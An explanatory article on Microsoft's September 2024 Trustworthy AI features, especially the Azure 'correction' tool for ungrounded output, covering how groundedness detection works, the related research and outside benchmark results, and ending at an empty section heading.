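# Microsoft's Trustworthy AI announcements of September 2024

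## What did Microsoft announce in September 2024?

Trustworthy AI is Microsoft's name for its commitments and products concerning the security, safety and privacy of artificial intelligence. On 24 September 2024 the company announced new features under that name. Most are for developers who build AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. One is for organisations that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

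Microsoft defined trustworthy AI as AI that is "secure, safe and private" and loosely sorted the announced features under those three words. Evaluations in Azure AI Studio, then Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, appear under both security, as a way to assess risk, and safety, as a way to measure quality. The best-known feature, correction, is listed under safety and rewrites statements in an AI system's output that the supplied source documents do not support.

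### Hallucination and groundedness

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by predicting repeatedly, one word or part of a word at a time. Running a trained model on new input is called inference, or "inferencing" in Microsoft's usage. The procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts, so a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

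Such output is usually called hallucination, a word that covers two different faults. A statement may be false, or it may lack support in the documents the model was supposed to work from. Microsoft's definition narrowed during 2024. In March, Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI to help you build more secure* (2024) defined hallucinations to include outputs that "misalign with common sense" as well as outputs that lack grounding data. In September, *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), the post that introduced correction on Microsoft's developer blog, included only outputs that lack support in grounding data. Software can test only the narrower definition by comparing two texts.

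That comparison needs a grounding document, a text the application's developer supplies as the source an answer must agree with. Grounding documents often reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model is trained on public data available at the time, but a business usually wants answers about its own products, prices or patients. A RAG application therefore fetches the relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives. An answer is grounded if the grounding document supports it, and ungrounded if the document contradicts it or can't be used to verify it.

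Whether an answer is grounded is separate from whether it is true. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers from a page giving the interest rate as 4.5% in July 2024 (a case adapted from *Groundedness detection*, Microsoft's documentation for the feature). The bank has since raised the rate to 5% but hasn't updated the page. If the chatbot tells a customer today that the rate is 4.5%, the answer is grounded but false. An answer of 5% would be true, but a groundedness check would flag it.

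In the same documentation, Microsoft advises developers to keep their grounding sources accurate and up to date, so the accuracy of the answers depends on whoever maintains those sources. At launch, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company also stressed that the feature makes output more reliable but doesn't guarantee perfection. Microsoft is less careful on the service's product page, where it advertises groundedness detection as a way to ensure that outputs are "reliable, accurate, and grounded in data", even though an answer can be grounded in inaccurate data.

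### The package and what became of it

Microsoft announced eight features at very different stages of release, counting the evaluations as one feature. "Preview" is Microsoft's label for a feature offered for trial with limited commitments, and "general availability" means release for production use. The confidential virtual machines were the only feature Microsoft announced as generally available that day.

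| Feature | Purpose | Status at launch | Latest documented status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Rewrites or removes text that the grounding documents do not support | Preview | Preview (2026) |
| Embedded Content Safety | Runs filters for harmful content on a device, without a cloud connection | Preview | Limited access, Windows only (2025); still listed in 2026 |
| New evaluations in Azure AI Studio | Measure the quality and relevance of an application's output, its risks, and how often it reproduces protected material | No label given | Evaluations in general: generally available in Microsoft Foundry (2026) |
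| Protected Material Detection for Code | Flags generated code that matches public code on GitHub | Preview | Standalone tool: preview (2026); version inside Azure OpenAI: generally available |
| Web-query transparency in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shows the searches that Copilot sends to Bing | "Coming soon" | Generally available for users by 19 November 2024; still offered in 2026 |
| Confidential inferencing for Whisper | Keeps audio and transcripts unreadable to the cloud operator while the model runs | Preview | No later status found |
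| Confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 processors | Protect data and models while a graphics processor works on them | Generally available | Still documented in 2025 |
| Azure OpenAI Data Zones | Keep processing within the US or the EU zone | "Coming soon" | Available since November 2024; Asia-Pacific zone added in 2026 |

Some of these features now appear under different names. Azure AI Studio had become Azure AI Foundry by 2025, the name used in Microsoft's *Content Safety in the Azure AI Foundry portal*, and Microsoft Foundry by 2026. Azure AI Content Safety, the service that contains groundedness detection and correction, appears as "Foundry Safety" on its product page, although the technical documentation keeps the older name. The evaluations also moved to Foundry, where Microsoft declared them generally available in 2026. That announcement covered the evaluation system as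 a whole and doesn't establish that every individual test is generally available.

Protected Material Detection for Code checks whether a model has reproduced somebody else's code, which may carry licence terms. It compares generated code with public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and returns links to the matches along with their licences. Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, already had this check. The September release opened it to developers using other companies' models (kenarcher, 2024, *Protected Material Detection for Code now in Preview in Azure AI Content*).

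The same post overstated the comparison database's coverage by saying it included all public GitHub repositories. Microsoft warned in that month's release notes, *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, that the index stopped at 6 November 2021, so the tool would miss anything newer. By 2026, Microsoft's *Quickstart* for the tool gave the cut-off as 6 April 2023 and still labelled the tool a preview. The related tool for ordinary text, such as song lyrics and articles, had moved from preview in November 2023 to general availability in August 2024.

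The code check has progressed further in Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft lists it as generally available and on by default. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, customers may also need to use it to be covered by the Customer Copyright Commitment, the company's promise to defend them against copyright claims over AI output.

Tony_Xing (2024), in *Announcing the public preview of Hybrid Azure AI Content Safety (AACS)*, presented Embedded Content Safety as a way to keep checking content where the internet connection is poor or absent, with Windows PCs first and more platforms planned. Microsoft's 2025 documentation still listed support for only Windows and C++. The embedded models scan text and images for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. They do not include groundedness detection, so correction does not work offline through them.

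The on-device models are also lighter than the cloud versions and may give different results. In Microsoft's benchmarks, a text check took 103 to 320 milliseconds on two Intel processors, depending on the chip and the number of threads, and 26 milliseconds on an NVIDIA laptop graphics card. Only customers who work directly with Microsoft's account teams can register for access. Microsoft's 2026 catalogue entry *Azure AI Content Safety* still lists deployment on devices, but no notice of general availability was found.

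Microsoft made Copilot's web queries visible to users fairly quickly. When Copilot needs current information, it composes a short search query from the user's prompt and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with the identities of the user and the organisation removed. Users previously could not see what the query contained. In *Introducing greater transparency and control for web search queries in Microsoft 365*, alexpozin, suhelp and arishojaswi (2024) announced that users would see the exact query among the citations under an answer, and that administrators would be able to search the queries in audit logs and in legal discovery. An update to the post on 19 November 2024 reported that the user feature was generally available and the administrator feature was rolling out. In 2026 Microsoft still offered a Sources button that displays the exact query. Commenters on the post asked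 how long Bing keeps the queries, and one later complained that nobody had answered.

Data Zones let a customer choose an area larger than a single Azure region, and Microsoft spreads the work across the regions inside it. Previously, because models were not available in every region, a customer who needed to keep data in one part of the world often had to manage several deployments and route traffic between them. Data Zones became available on 1 November 2024, according to Microsoft (2024). By 2026 Microsoft was selling them with pay-per-use billing, with reserved capacity and for large batch jobs, and that year it added an Asia-Pacific zone. The European zone may not meet some customers' strict legal requirements, because as of May 2026 it included regions in Norway and Switzerland, which are not members of the European Union.

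The two remaining features protect data even while a program is using it. Confidential virtual machines are rented computers with this protection built into their hardware, and the new ones extended it to NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. In *General Availability*, Krishnaprasad_Hande (2024) recommended them for small and medium-sized models and listed two launch regions, East US 2 and West Europe. Microsoft still documented the series in 2025. Confidential inferencing applies the same kind of protection to a finished service, Whisper, which is OpenAI's speech-to-text model.

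### Why the package came then

Correction grew out of groundedness detection, a product that identified which passages of an answer the source did not support but gave developers no guidance on what to do about them. Microsoft had announced groundedness detection six months earlier, on 28 March 2024, together with tools against prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model). Groundedness detection entered public preview that same month, according to Microsoft's release notes.

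According to katelynrothney, customers then began to ask, "What else can we do with this information once it's detected besides blocking?" Blocking is crude because most ungrounded answers also contain grounded text. Withholding the whole answer loses that text, and cutting only the flagged sentences may leave the answer incoherent. Rewriting the flagged sentences could avoid both problems.

Microsoft also stood to gain sales from correction. katelynrothney wrote that concern about hallucination had held back many deployments in "higher-stakes domains like medicine", as well as the release of Copilots to the general public. By this account, correction would "unblock" the former and let organisations offer chat assistants to their customers "with confidence". This is a vendor's account of its own market, and katelynrothney gave no figures and named no customer who had been waiting. Unity,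 a maker of games software, and the fashion retailer ASOS appear in the main announcement's customer stories as users of the existing content filters, but Microsoft named nobody who had tried correction.

Outside observers described a similar hesitation among buyers. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI, told TechTarget in *Microsoft introduces new safety tools for generative AI* that generative AI might "wither as experimental projects" without better control of such problems. Jason Wong of the research firm Gartner expected hallucination to persist and thought companies could only try to mitigate it.

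Microsoft's competitors were also selling ways to reduce hallucinations. Amazon's cloud division had introduced Guardrails for Bedrock that summer, which TechTarget credited with filtering out more than half of hallucinated responses, and Google had announced new safeguards in May. The Decoder compared Microsoft's correction feature to a Google feature that ties answers to search results. Checking answers against sources was already common, so Katelynrothney's description of correction as the first of its kind depends on the rewriting step.

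Microsoft had just published the first progress report of its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme that commits it to putting security ahead of everything else, and it cited the report in the Trustworthy AI announcement as evidence of that commitment. CRN's *Microsoft Boosts AI Systems Security With Hallucination Correction, Confidential Inferencing* reported that a week before the announcement, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of rival software company Salesforce, had attacked Microsoft's Copilot strategy and the hallucination rate of other companies' AI products at his firm's annual conference. Microsoft did not present the package as a reply to Benioff, and such features take longer than a week to build.

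## How does correction find and rewrite unsupported statements?

Correction is an optional last step of groundedness detection. The developer's application generates an answer, sends it to Azure AI Content Safety with the grounding documents, and receives the flagged passages and a rewritten text. In Microsoft's original version of the interest-rate example, the chatbot answers 5%, and correction should change the figure to 4.5%.

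| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Domain | Generic |
| Task | Question answering |
| User's question | "What is the current interest rate?" |
| Answer to check | "The interest rate is 5%." |
| Grounding document | "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." |
| Corrected answer | "The interest rate is 4.5%." |

### From flag to rewrite

Microsoft fine-tuned a language model for the first check, which means training it further on one narrow task. That task is natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether a source entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Some developers had instead been asking a general-purpose model whether an answer was grounded, but Microsoft wrote in March 2024 that this missed too many ungrounded claims.

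A claim counts as grounded only if the source entails it. The 5% answer contradicts its source, so the NLI model should flag it. If the chatbot had added that the rate was fixed for two years, the model should flag that too, because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The service then returns the flagged passages and the proportion of the answer they make up, from 0 to 1. The proportion here is 1 because the answer's only sentence is flagged.

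A developer can also ask for the reason behind each flag. In an example in Microsoft's November 2024 guide for developers, the source is a post by a bank employee who earns 10 an hour, and the answer under test gives the wage as 12. The sample explanation is that the source mentions 10 but not 12, so the claim is "neutral". "Contradiction" would be the better label because the source gives a different current wage. Both labels lead to a flag, but a developer who relied on the explanation would get a slightly wrong account of the error.

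If the developer has turned correction on, the service sends a flagged sentence in a new request to a large language model, which compares it with the grounding document. According to katelynrothney, the model may delete a sentence that is unrelated to the document. If some of the sentence comes from the document, the model rewrites the sentence to match the document. The interest-rate answer is on the document's subject, so the model keeps the sentence and changes the number. The service returns both the new text and the flagged original, and the application can show the user only the new text.

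Correction can introduce an error. If the page in the same example is out of date and the rate really is 5%, the rewriting model replaces a true figure with a false one. Detection alone would have flagged the true figure but left it in place.

Microsoft's corrected sentence also leaves out "As of July 2024", the only words that might have warned the customer that the figure was old. Strictly, a document about July 2024 doesn't support an undated claim about today's rate, so the corrected answer may itself be ungrounded.

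### Settings, limits and current status

As of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation lists a medical domain for healthcare and scientific text and a generic domain for everything else. The task can be set to either summarization or question answering. Microsoft says these settings adjust both detection and correction, but gives no figures for how much difference they make.

Developers can choose, separately from correction, whether the service explains why it flagged a passage. Microsoft recommends the reasoning mode, which provides these explanations, for development and debugging, and the faster non-reasoning mode for live applications.

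Customers must supply their own rewriting model. In the November 2024 guide, Microsoft required them to run a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o through Azure and give Content Safety permission to call it. Only two versions of GPT-4o worked. Microsoft warned that correction adds processing time and fees, and it advised customers to keep the model in the same region as the Content Safety service for speed and data privacy.

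Groundedness detection supports only English. The service accepts text in other languages without an error message, so a developer could run it on German answers and get results of unknown quality. The general product page could encourage this mistake because it lists eight languages, including German, for the Content Safety models as a whole.

In June 2024 Microsoft capped the grounding documents at 55,000 characters per request, roughly 9,000 English words, and the answer and question at 7,500 characters. Anything longer produced an error. A developer with longer documents has to choose which passages to send, and the NLI model will probably flag any claim supported only by a passage that was left out. The 2026 documentation refers readers to a separate page for the current limits.

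The service also runs only in certain Azure regions. In May 2024 Microsoft listed three: East US 2, West US and Sweden Central. The 2026 documentation again refers readers to a separate list of regions.

Correction was still a preview in May 2026, twenty months after its launch. The Chinese edition of Microsoft's developer guide, *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, also carried the preview label that month and still used the 15 September 2024 version of the interface. On the newest page, the November 2026 product page, Microsoft advertises that the service can "identify and correct" hallucinations but doesn't say whether the feature is in preview or generally available.

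Groundedness detection has also become one of the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, which are checks that a developer can attach to a model. In June 2026 Microsoft labelled this version a preview too. It worked for models but not for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. The guardrail could annotate an ungrounded answer, or annotate and block it, but could not rewrite it. A developer who wanted correction therefore had to call the separate Content Safety service.

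### Checking sentences, then details

Microsoft's Responsible AI team has published two papers on systems that resemble parts of this pipeline, though neither paper specifies the product itself. Both use "hallucination" in the narrower sense of ungrounded text.

The earlier paper covers both detection and rewriting. Lei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Natural Language Inference for Reducing Large Language Model Ungrounded Hallucinations*, describe a method called CoNLI, which works as follows:

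1. Split the answer into sentences and discard any that make no factual claim.
2. Give a language model the source and one sentence. The model finds the relevant passage, writes out its reasoning and decides whether the source entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Anything other than entailment is a flag.
3. In each sentence that passes, use a separate tool to find entities of nine kinds, including people, places, date ranges, numbers and currencies.
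4. Mark one entity at a time and ask the model whether the source supports that detail. A single failure flags the whole sentence.
5. Send the source, the full answer and the reasons for every flag to a rewriting model.

Lei and colleagues added the entity check because they had found that language models can overlook details when a sentence contains many facts. Their detector prompts the general-purpose models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning, while Microsoft's product relies on a fine-tuned model.

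The prompt also includes odd instructions for the model to flag a sentence only when "very confident" and to pass a sentence whose only error is a person's age. The second instruction would work poorly for medical records.

The rewriting step is closer to the product's. The prompt tells the model to rewrite the flagged sentences, leave the others unchanged and remove a sentence if the source has too little information to fix it. Lei and colleagues write that the rewriter "strictly trusts" the detector so that it can focus on fluency. A false alarm can therefore lead the rewriter to change or remove a sound sentence, and an error that the detector misses stays in the answer.

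CoNLI's hallucination detection was tested on six datasets. Two are synthetic, one with 2,130 summaries and the other with 4,170 answers, and half the texts in each contain a planted hallucination. The other four hold 2,577 summaries or summary sentences written by earlier language models and labelled by people. Detection was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses ungrounded text or flags grounded text. With GPT-4, CoNLI averaged 0.763 on the synthetic sets and 0.818 on the others, higher than the existing detectors in the comparison.

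The entity check helped overall. On the synthetic summaries, it raised GPT-4's F1 for ungrounded texts from 0.578 to 0.628 but lowered it for grounded texts from 0.753 to 0.725. It caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, and under CoNLI's rules the rewriter acts on both.

Lei and colleagues tested rewriting on three of the datasets, scoring the texts before and after. All scores run from 0 to 100.

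| Measure | Synthetic summaries | Synthetic answers | Summaries by earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that pass CoNLI's own GPT-4 check | 49.5 → 66.0 | 24.1 → 80.2 | 88.3 → 96.2 |
| AlignScore, a separate groundedness model | 57.5 → 76.1 | 28.4 → 76.2 | 82.0 → 90.8 |
| FactCC, another separate model | 18.0 → 20.7 | 36.4 → 40.5 | 84.5 → 87.8 |
| Word overlap with a reference text (Rouge-1) | 38.5 → 39.6 | 9.3 → 25.5 | 31.7 → 31.3 |

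Every groundedness score rose, which is evidence that rewriting can bring a text closer to its source. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. CoNLI's own check is the weakest evidence, because the same method chose which sentences to rewrite. Of the two measures independent of CoNLI, AlignScore rose by between 9 and 48 points, while FactCC rose by only 3 or 4. All of these measures are automatic, so we don't know whether human readers would have found the rewritten texts accurate.

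The first row also shows how much the detector missed. In the two synthetic sets, the texts before rewriting must be the ones with planted hallucinations, because the grounded versions served as the reference texts and the average word overlap would have been at least 50 if they had made up half of the input. So the GPT-4 check passed about half of the ungrounded summaries and a quarter of the ungrounded answers before rewriting. After rewriting, about a third of the summaries still failed it.

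### Explaining the flags

CoNLI calls a large model for every sentence and then again for the entities, which is slow for a live chatbot. *SLM Meets LLM* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a small language model to screen every sentence and a large one, GPT-4 Turbo, to explain only the flagged sentences. Since most sentences in practice are grounded, the large model runs rarely. This division resembles the product's two modes, and the paper cites Microsoft's groundedness documentation as an example of an application where speed matters.

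The small model may wrongly flag a sentence as ungrounded. GPT-4 Turbo, which is instructed to explain why the sentence is ungrounded, may then generate an explanation of why the source supports it. A user who saw both the flag and that explanation would have little reason to trust either.

Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching such explanations. In one prompt, they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "UNKNOWN" if it could find no fault in the sentence. In the other, they gave it twelve categories of hallucination, such as a wrong number or a claim missing from the source, and reserved the twelfth for sentences that fitted none of the others or that the source supported. In one worked example from the prompts, someone posts that their boyfriend rarely makes time to meet and cancels plans, and the sentence to explain says that the writer feels neglected. The post never uses that word but implies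 it, so the sentence belongs in the twelfth category.

Hu and colleagues simulated a small detector instead of running one. They treated every text in their four datasets as flagged, so the grounded texts served as false alarms. Human annotators then judged whether each explanation supported or contradicted the flag. Recall in the table below is the share of contradictory explanations marked with each prompt.

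| Dataset | Ungrounded texts | Grounded texts (false alarms) | Recall with "UNKNOWN" | Recall with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHNET (news headlines) | 216 | 439 | 0.380 | 0.998 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 813 | 2,187 | 0.212 | 0.997 |
| HaluQA (answers) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.418 | 0.998 |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.077 | 0.999 |

The categories worked far better. After Hu and colleagues removed the explanations that this prompt marked, only about 0.1–1% of explanations still contradicted the flag. That is good consistency between two models, but it doesn't establish that the flags were right.

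The paper tests that separately by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's objections with the true labels. Using the categories, GPT-4 Turbo recognised between 61% and 82% of the false alarms, depending on the dataset. It also cleared some ungrounded texts, which made up about 24% of the summaries it cleared. An application that cancelled a flag whenever GPT-4 Turbo objected would let those errors through to the user.

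The 0.1–1% range also appeared in news coverage of correction, with a different meaning. The Decoder reported that, in the best cases, only 0.1–1% of inconsistencies between a text and its sources remain after correction, though it added that this didn't mean 99% of all output was error-free. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how many inconsistencies remain after correction, because their system has no rewriting step. Their figure also counts some mistakes as successes. On HaluQA, GPT-4 Turbo failed to recognise 39% of the grounded answers as false alarms and explained them as errors instead, and those explanations count as consistent because they agree with the mistaken flag.

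## Can automatic correction solve hallucination?

Correction can't guarantee an answer free of ungrounded statements, and Microsoft didn't promise that in September 2024. The feature can plausibly reduce how many of them reach users. Critics at launch mostly doubted that hallucination could be eliminated, but a customer deciding whether to turn correction on needs to know how large the reduction is and how much sound text the rewriting damages.

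### Is hallucination inevitable?

Os Keyes, then a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, told TechCrunch that trying to rid generative AI of hallucinations was "like trying to eliminate hydrogen from water". According to Windows Central's *Microsoft unveils new Correction tool to address AI hallucinations*, Keyes also expected correction to create as many problems as it solved.

Microsoft was already calling ungrounded output an inherent feature of generative AI, which monitoring could significantly reduce, when it launched groundedness detection in March 2024. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, similarly said in Euronews' *Microsoft claims new AI correction feature can fix hallucinations* that correction would probably reduce hallucinations but that eliminating them was impossible "with the current architecture".

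Theorists disagree about how far the hydrogen comparison holds. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable true answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, whether or not a source document is involved. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu's definition, "I don't know" would presumably count as a hallucination, so the two results are compatible.

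Kalai and colleagues do expect errors from a base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, on predicting text. They compare writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. To use the model as a judge, they count a statement as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they test it on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They then prove this bound:

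error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text. Both subtracted terms are often small. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore often state a wrong one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

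Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. For example, a model told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident would lose nine points for each error.

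OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show how abstaining can reduce errors. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got only 26% wrong, with almost as many right answers (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong.

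The theory offers some support for correction, because if judging is easier than writing, a separate check may catch errors that the writing model makes. But the bound applies to a single model that both writes and judges, so customers can't use it to work out how good Azure's detector is. Kalai and colleagues also warn that retrieving documents doesn't fully solve hallucination, because the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

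### Does agreement with a document justify confidence?

An answer can match its grounding document and still be false. Gartner analyst Jason Wong therefore advised companies to improve their search and document management first, since the quality of the retrieved information largely determines the quality of the output. *Microsoft claims new Correction tool to fix AI hallucinations* (Griffin, 2025) reproduces the Computerworld launch report in which he gave this advice.

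According to Windows Central, a Microsoft spokesperson said that correction wouldn't solve the accuracy problem but would align output with grounding documents. The company also told Euronews that rewritten content "better aligns with connected data sources". If the document is right and the answer contradicts it, aligning the answer with the document makes it true, so The Decoder overstated the limitation when it reported that the process does not improve overall accuracy.

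The reply is harder to reconcile with the claim by katelynrothney that correction lets organisations deploy assistants "with confidence" and helps unblock uses in medicine. A hospital could be confident only if it knew roughly how many ungrounded statements would remain. Dhar noted that Microsoft had made no quantitative claim, and thought supporting one would take a huge amount of data on known hallucinations. Wong observed that none of the largest cloud companies promised to eliminate hallucinations or even to reach "certain thresholds of accuracy". Jesse Kommandeur of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies read a paper that Microsoft had confirmed was about the feature, and thought it looked promising, though the technology was probably still evolving.

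Some critics also feared that the tool would give users a false sense of security. Windows Central attributed this worry to experts in general, and Digital Watch's *Microsoft unveils tool to fix AI hallucinations amid expert concerns* to unnamed researchers. Errors in the launch coverage suggest the worry was reasonable. Windows Central described the tool as fact-checking output against a credible source, and Griffin wrote that it looks for responses unconnected to the data used to train the model. In fact, the service compares an answer with whatever documents the developer supplies, credible or not. If technology writers misunderstood the feature, customers of a bank or hospital could easily misunderstand it too.

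A developer could reduce the risk by showing each flagged sentence beside its replacement, but this would lose some of the smoothness that makes rewriting attractive.

### What can a fallible checker achieve?

Correction uses one model to find errors and another to repair them, and both make mistakes. Microsoft researchers Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* that large language models are poor at detecting hallucinations in their own output because they tend to treat it as true. Azure's detector is a separate, fine-tuned model, which should help with that weakness.

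General-purpose models have also done poorly at checking other models' output. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports that none of the six models tested on real conversations was reliable enough when simply prompted to look for hallucinations. Larger models generally did better, and the best of the six, Qwen-3-32B, was far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the result may not hold for those models.

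This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the errors combine. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 sentences, 50 of them ungrounded. The detector catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 grounded sentences. The rewriter repairs 36 of the 40. The second column applies the same error rates, rounded to whole sentences, to a better assistant that writes only 10 ungrounded sentences.

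| Invented example, per 1,000 sentences | 50 ungrounded | 10 ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded sentences caught | 40 | 8 |
| Sound sentences wrongly flagged | 38 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 49% | 83% |
| Ungrounded sentences repaired | 36 | 7 |
| Ungrounded sentences left, if no sound sentence is damaged | 14 | 3 |

With the first assistant, correction reduces the number of ungrounded sentences from 50 to 14. The detector misses 10 of these, and the rewriter fails to repair the other 4. Nearly half of the flagged sentences, 38 in all, are false alarms, and each one that the rewriter damages adds one to the 14. It would have to damage 36 of them to cancel the benefit.

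With the better assistant, damaging 7 of the 40 wrongly flagged sentences would be enough. So correction becomes harder to justify as the underlying model improves, unless the detector improves too. Counting sentences also doesn't account for how serious each error is, and one wrong drug dose could outweigh many harmless repairs.

### Microsoft's figures from a separate system

The most detailed evidence from real use comes from the system that Wang and colleagues built for Microsoft products that run on language models. It is separate from the Azure feature but has the same two stages, detection and rewriting. It handles only errors that a comparison with the source can reveal. It works as follows:

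1. An entity recogniser looks for names, dates and similar details in the output that the source doesn't support.
2. An NLI model judges whether the source supports the text.
3. A span-based model marks the particular words that lack support.
4. A set of decision trees combines the results into one score. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled.
5. GPT-4 rewrites the flagged text. The system then checks the result again.

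Wang and colleagues chose several detectors because hallucinations vary. In a sample of outputs they examined by hand, only 5% of the errors that contradicted the source involved a new entity, so a check for unfamiliar names would have missed most of them.

The detectors were tested separately on 1,400 summaries from an internal benchmark and on 1,700 examples from SummaC, a public benchmark. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector catches.

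| Detector | Internal precision | Internal recall | SummaC precision | SummaC recall | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recogniser | 49.6% | 39.7% | 90.2% | 57.2% | Not given |
| NLI model | 53.9% | 59.1% | 86.4% | 71.7% | 1.2 |
| Span-based model | 61.0% | 66.8% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 66.2% | 89.6% | 74.3% | 7.9 |

The span-based model roughly matched GPT-4 and was about six times as fast. All four did much worse on Microsoft's internal data than on the public benchmark, so public scores may be a poor guide to performance on any one customer's documents.

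Rewriting also involved a trade-off between quality and speed. A prompt that made GPT-4 reason at length and rewrite the whole text fixed 66.0% of hallucinations and produced an average of 587 tokens (words or parts of words). A shorter prompt that rewrote only the hallucinated sentences fixed 44.7% and produced 130 tokens. Wang and colleagues judged the shorter prompt the better balance.

Wang and colleagues also had a person check the full process on 630 bullet points from summaries. The system flagged 25, and the reviewer agreed with 15 of those flags. The rewriter fixed 10 of the 15, so there were as many false alarms as successful repairs. They don't report how many errors remained among the 605 unflagged points, or how rewriting changed the 10 wrongly flagged ones, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown.

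In production, the system blocked 3.2% of outputs over one month when it could only detect hallucinations, and 0.58% once it could also rewrite them. This drop of about 80% is good evidence that rewriting lets more answers through, but weaker evidence that those answers are sound, because the block rate doesn't include hallucinations the system misses. Rewriting added no delay to most requests, but it added 4.7 seconds at the 98th percentile.

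GPT-4 labelled the training data, rewrote the text and judged the results in production, so any kind of error it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at every stage. Human labels also contain errors. When Wang and colleagues examined 20 outputs on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, the annotators were wrong about 11, usually because they had missed a hallucination, and GPT-4 was wrong about 9.

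### Outside tests of Azure's detector

Several companies have tested Azure's groundedness detection, but they sell competing or related products. The most thorough of these tests is *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025), from Quotient AI. It compares seven detectors on about 6,500 examples from existing datasets, half of them hallucinated, meaning ungrounded. Quotient's own product came first, with 82% accuracy.

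Azure's detector came fifth of the seven, with an accuracy of 78%. It had the highest precision (78%) and the lowest recall (80%), so it raised fewer false alarms than the others but missed more ungrounded text. Its true performance may be lower, because Emery and colleagues couldn't get results from it for 304 of the longest examples, and long examples are generally harder.

Azure's accuracy varied widely with the type of text. It was 92% on summaries of dialogues but 50% on summaries of government reports, about the same as guessing. On two sets of biomedical texts it was 60% and 62%. Those scores cast some doubt on Microsoft's hope of unblocking medical applications, although the service's medical setting might change them.

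Customers should also expect lower precision than in this test, because half of the test examples were ungrounded. Azure's scores imply that it flagged about 22% of the grounded texts. If only 5% of texts were ungrounded and its error rates stayed the same, about five in six flags would be false alarms. The real share may be lower, since Emery and colleagues made the grounded examples harder by adding irrelevant passages to the sources.

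Shelf's *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* reports much lower recall. Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, took 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and shuffled 250 of the answers so they no longer matched their questions. Azure's detector caught 88 of the 250, a recall of 35%, and wrongly flagged 33 of the other 750. Shelf then ranked the service below GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Llama model, but those models' scores came from a different dataset, so the comparison isn't fair. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also reports that Azure's and Google's detectors lag in accuracy, and ranks the company's own tools first.

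Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between a recall of 80% and one of 35%. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, finds that these detectors are often trained and tested on substantially different problems. A customer would learn more from testing a detector on a few hundred labelled answers from its own application than from any of these rankings.

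All of these tests measure only detection. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published a test of the rewriting step in Azure's correction feature to measure how often it repairs a flagged sentence or damages a correct one.

Research on other systems shows that targeted rewriting can work. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) presents Finch-Zk, which compares the output of different models and corrects only the problematic segments. It raised answer accuracy by up to 9 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with models including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 4 Sonnet. Finch-Zk is designed to produce true answers and doesn't need a grounding document, so its results don't show that Azure's method works.

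### How often do models hallucinate?

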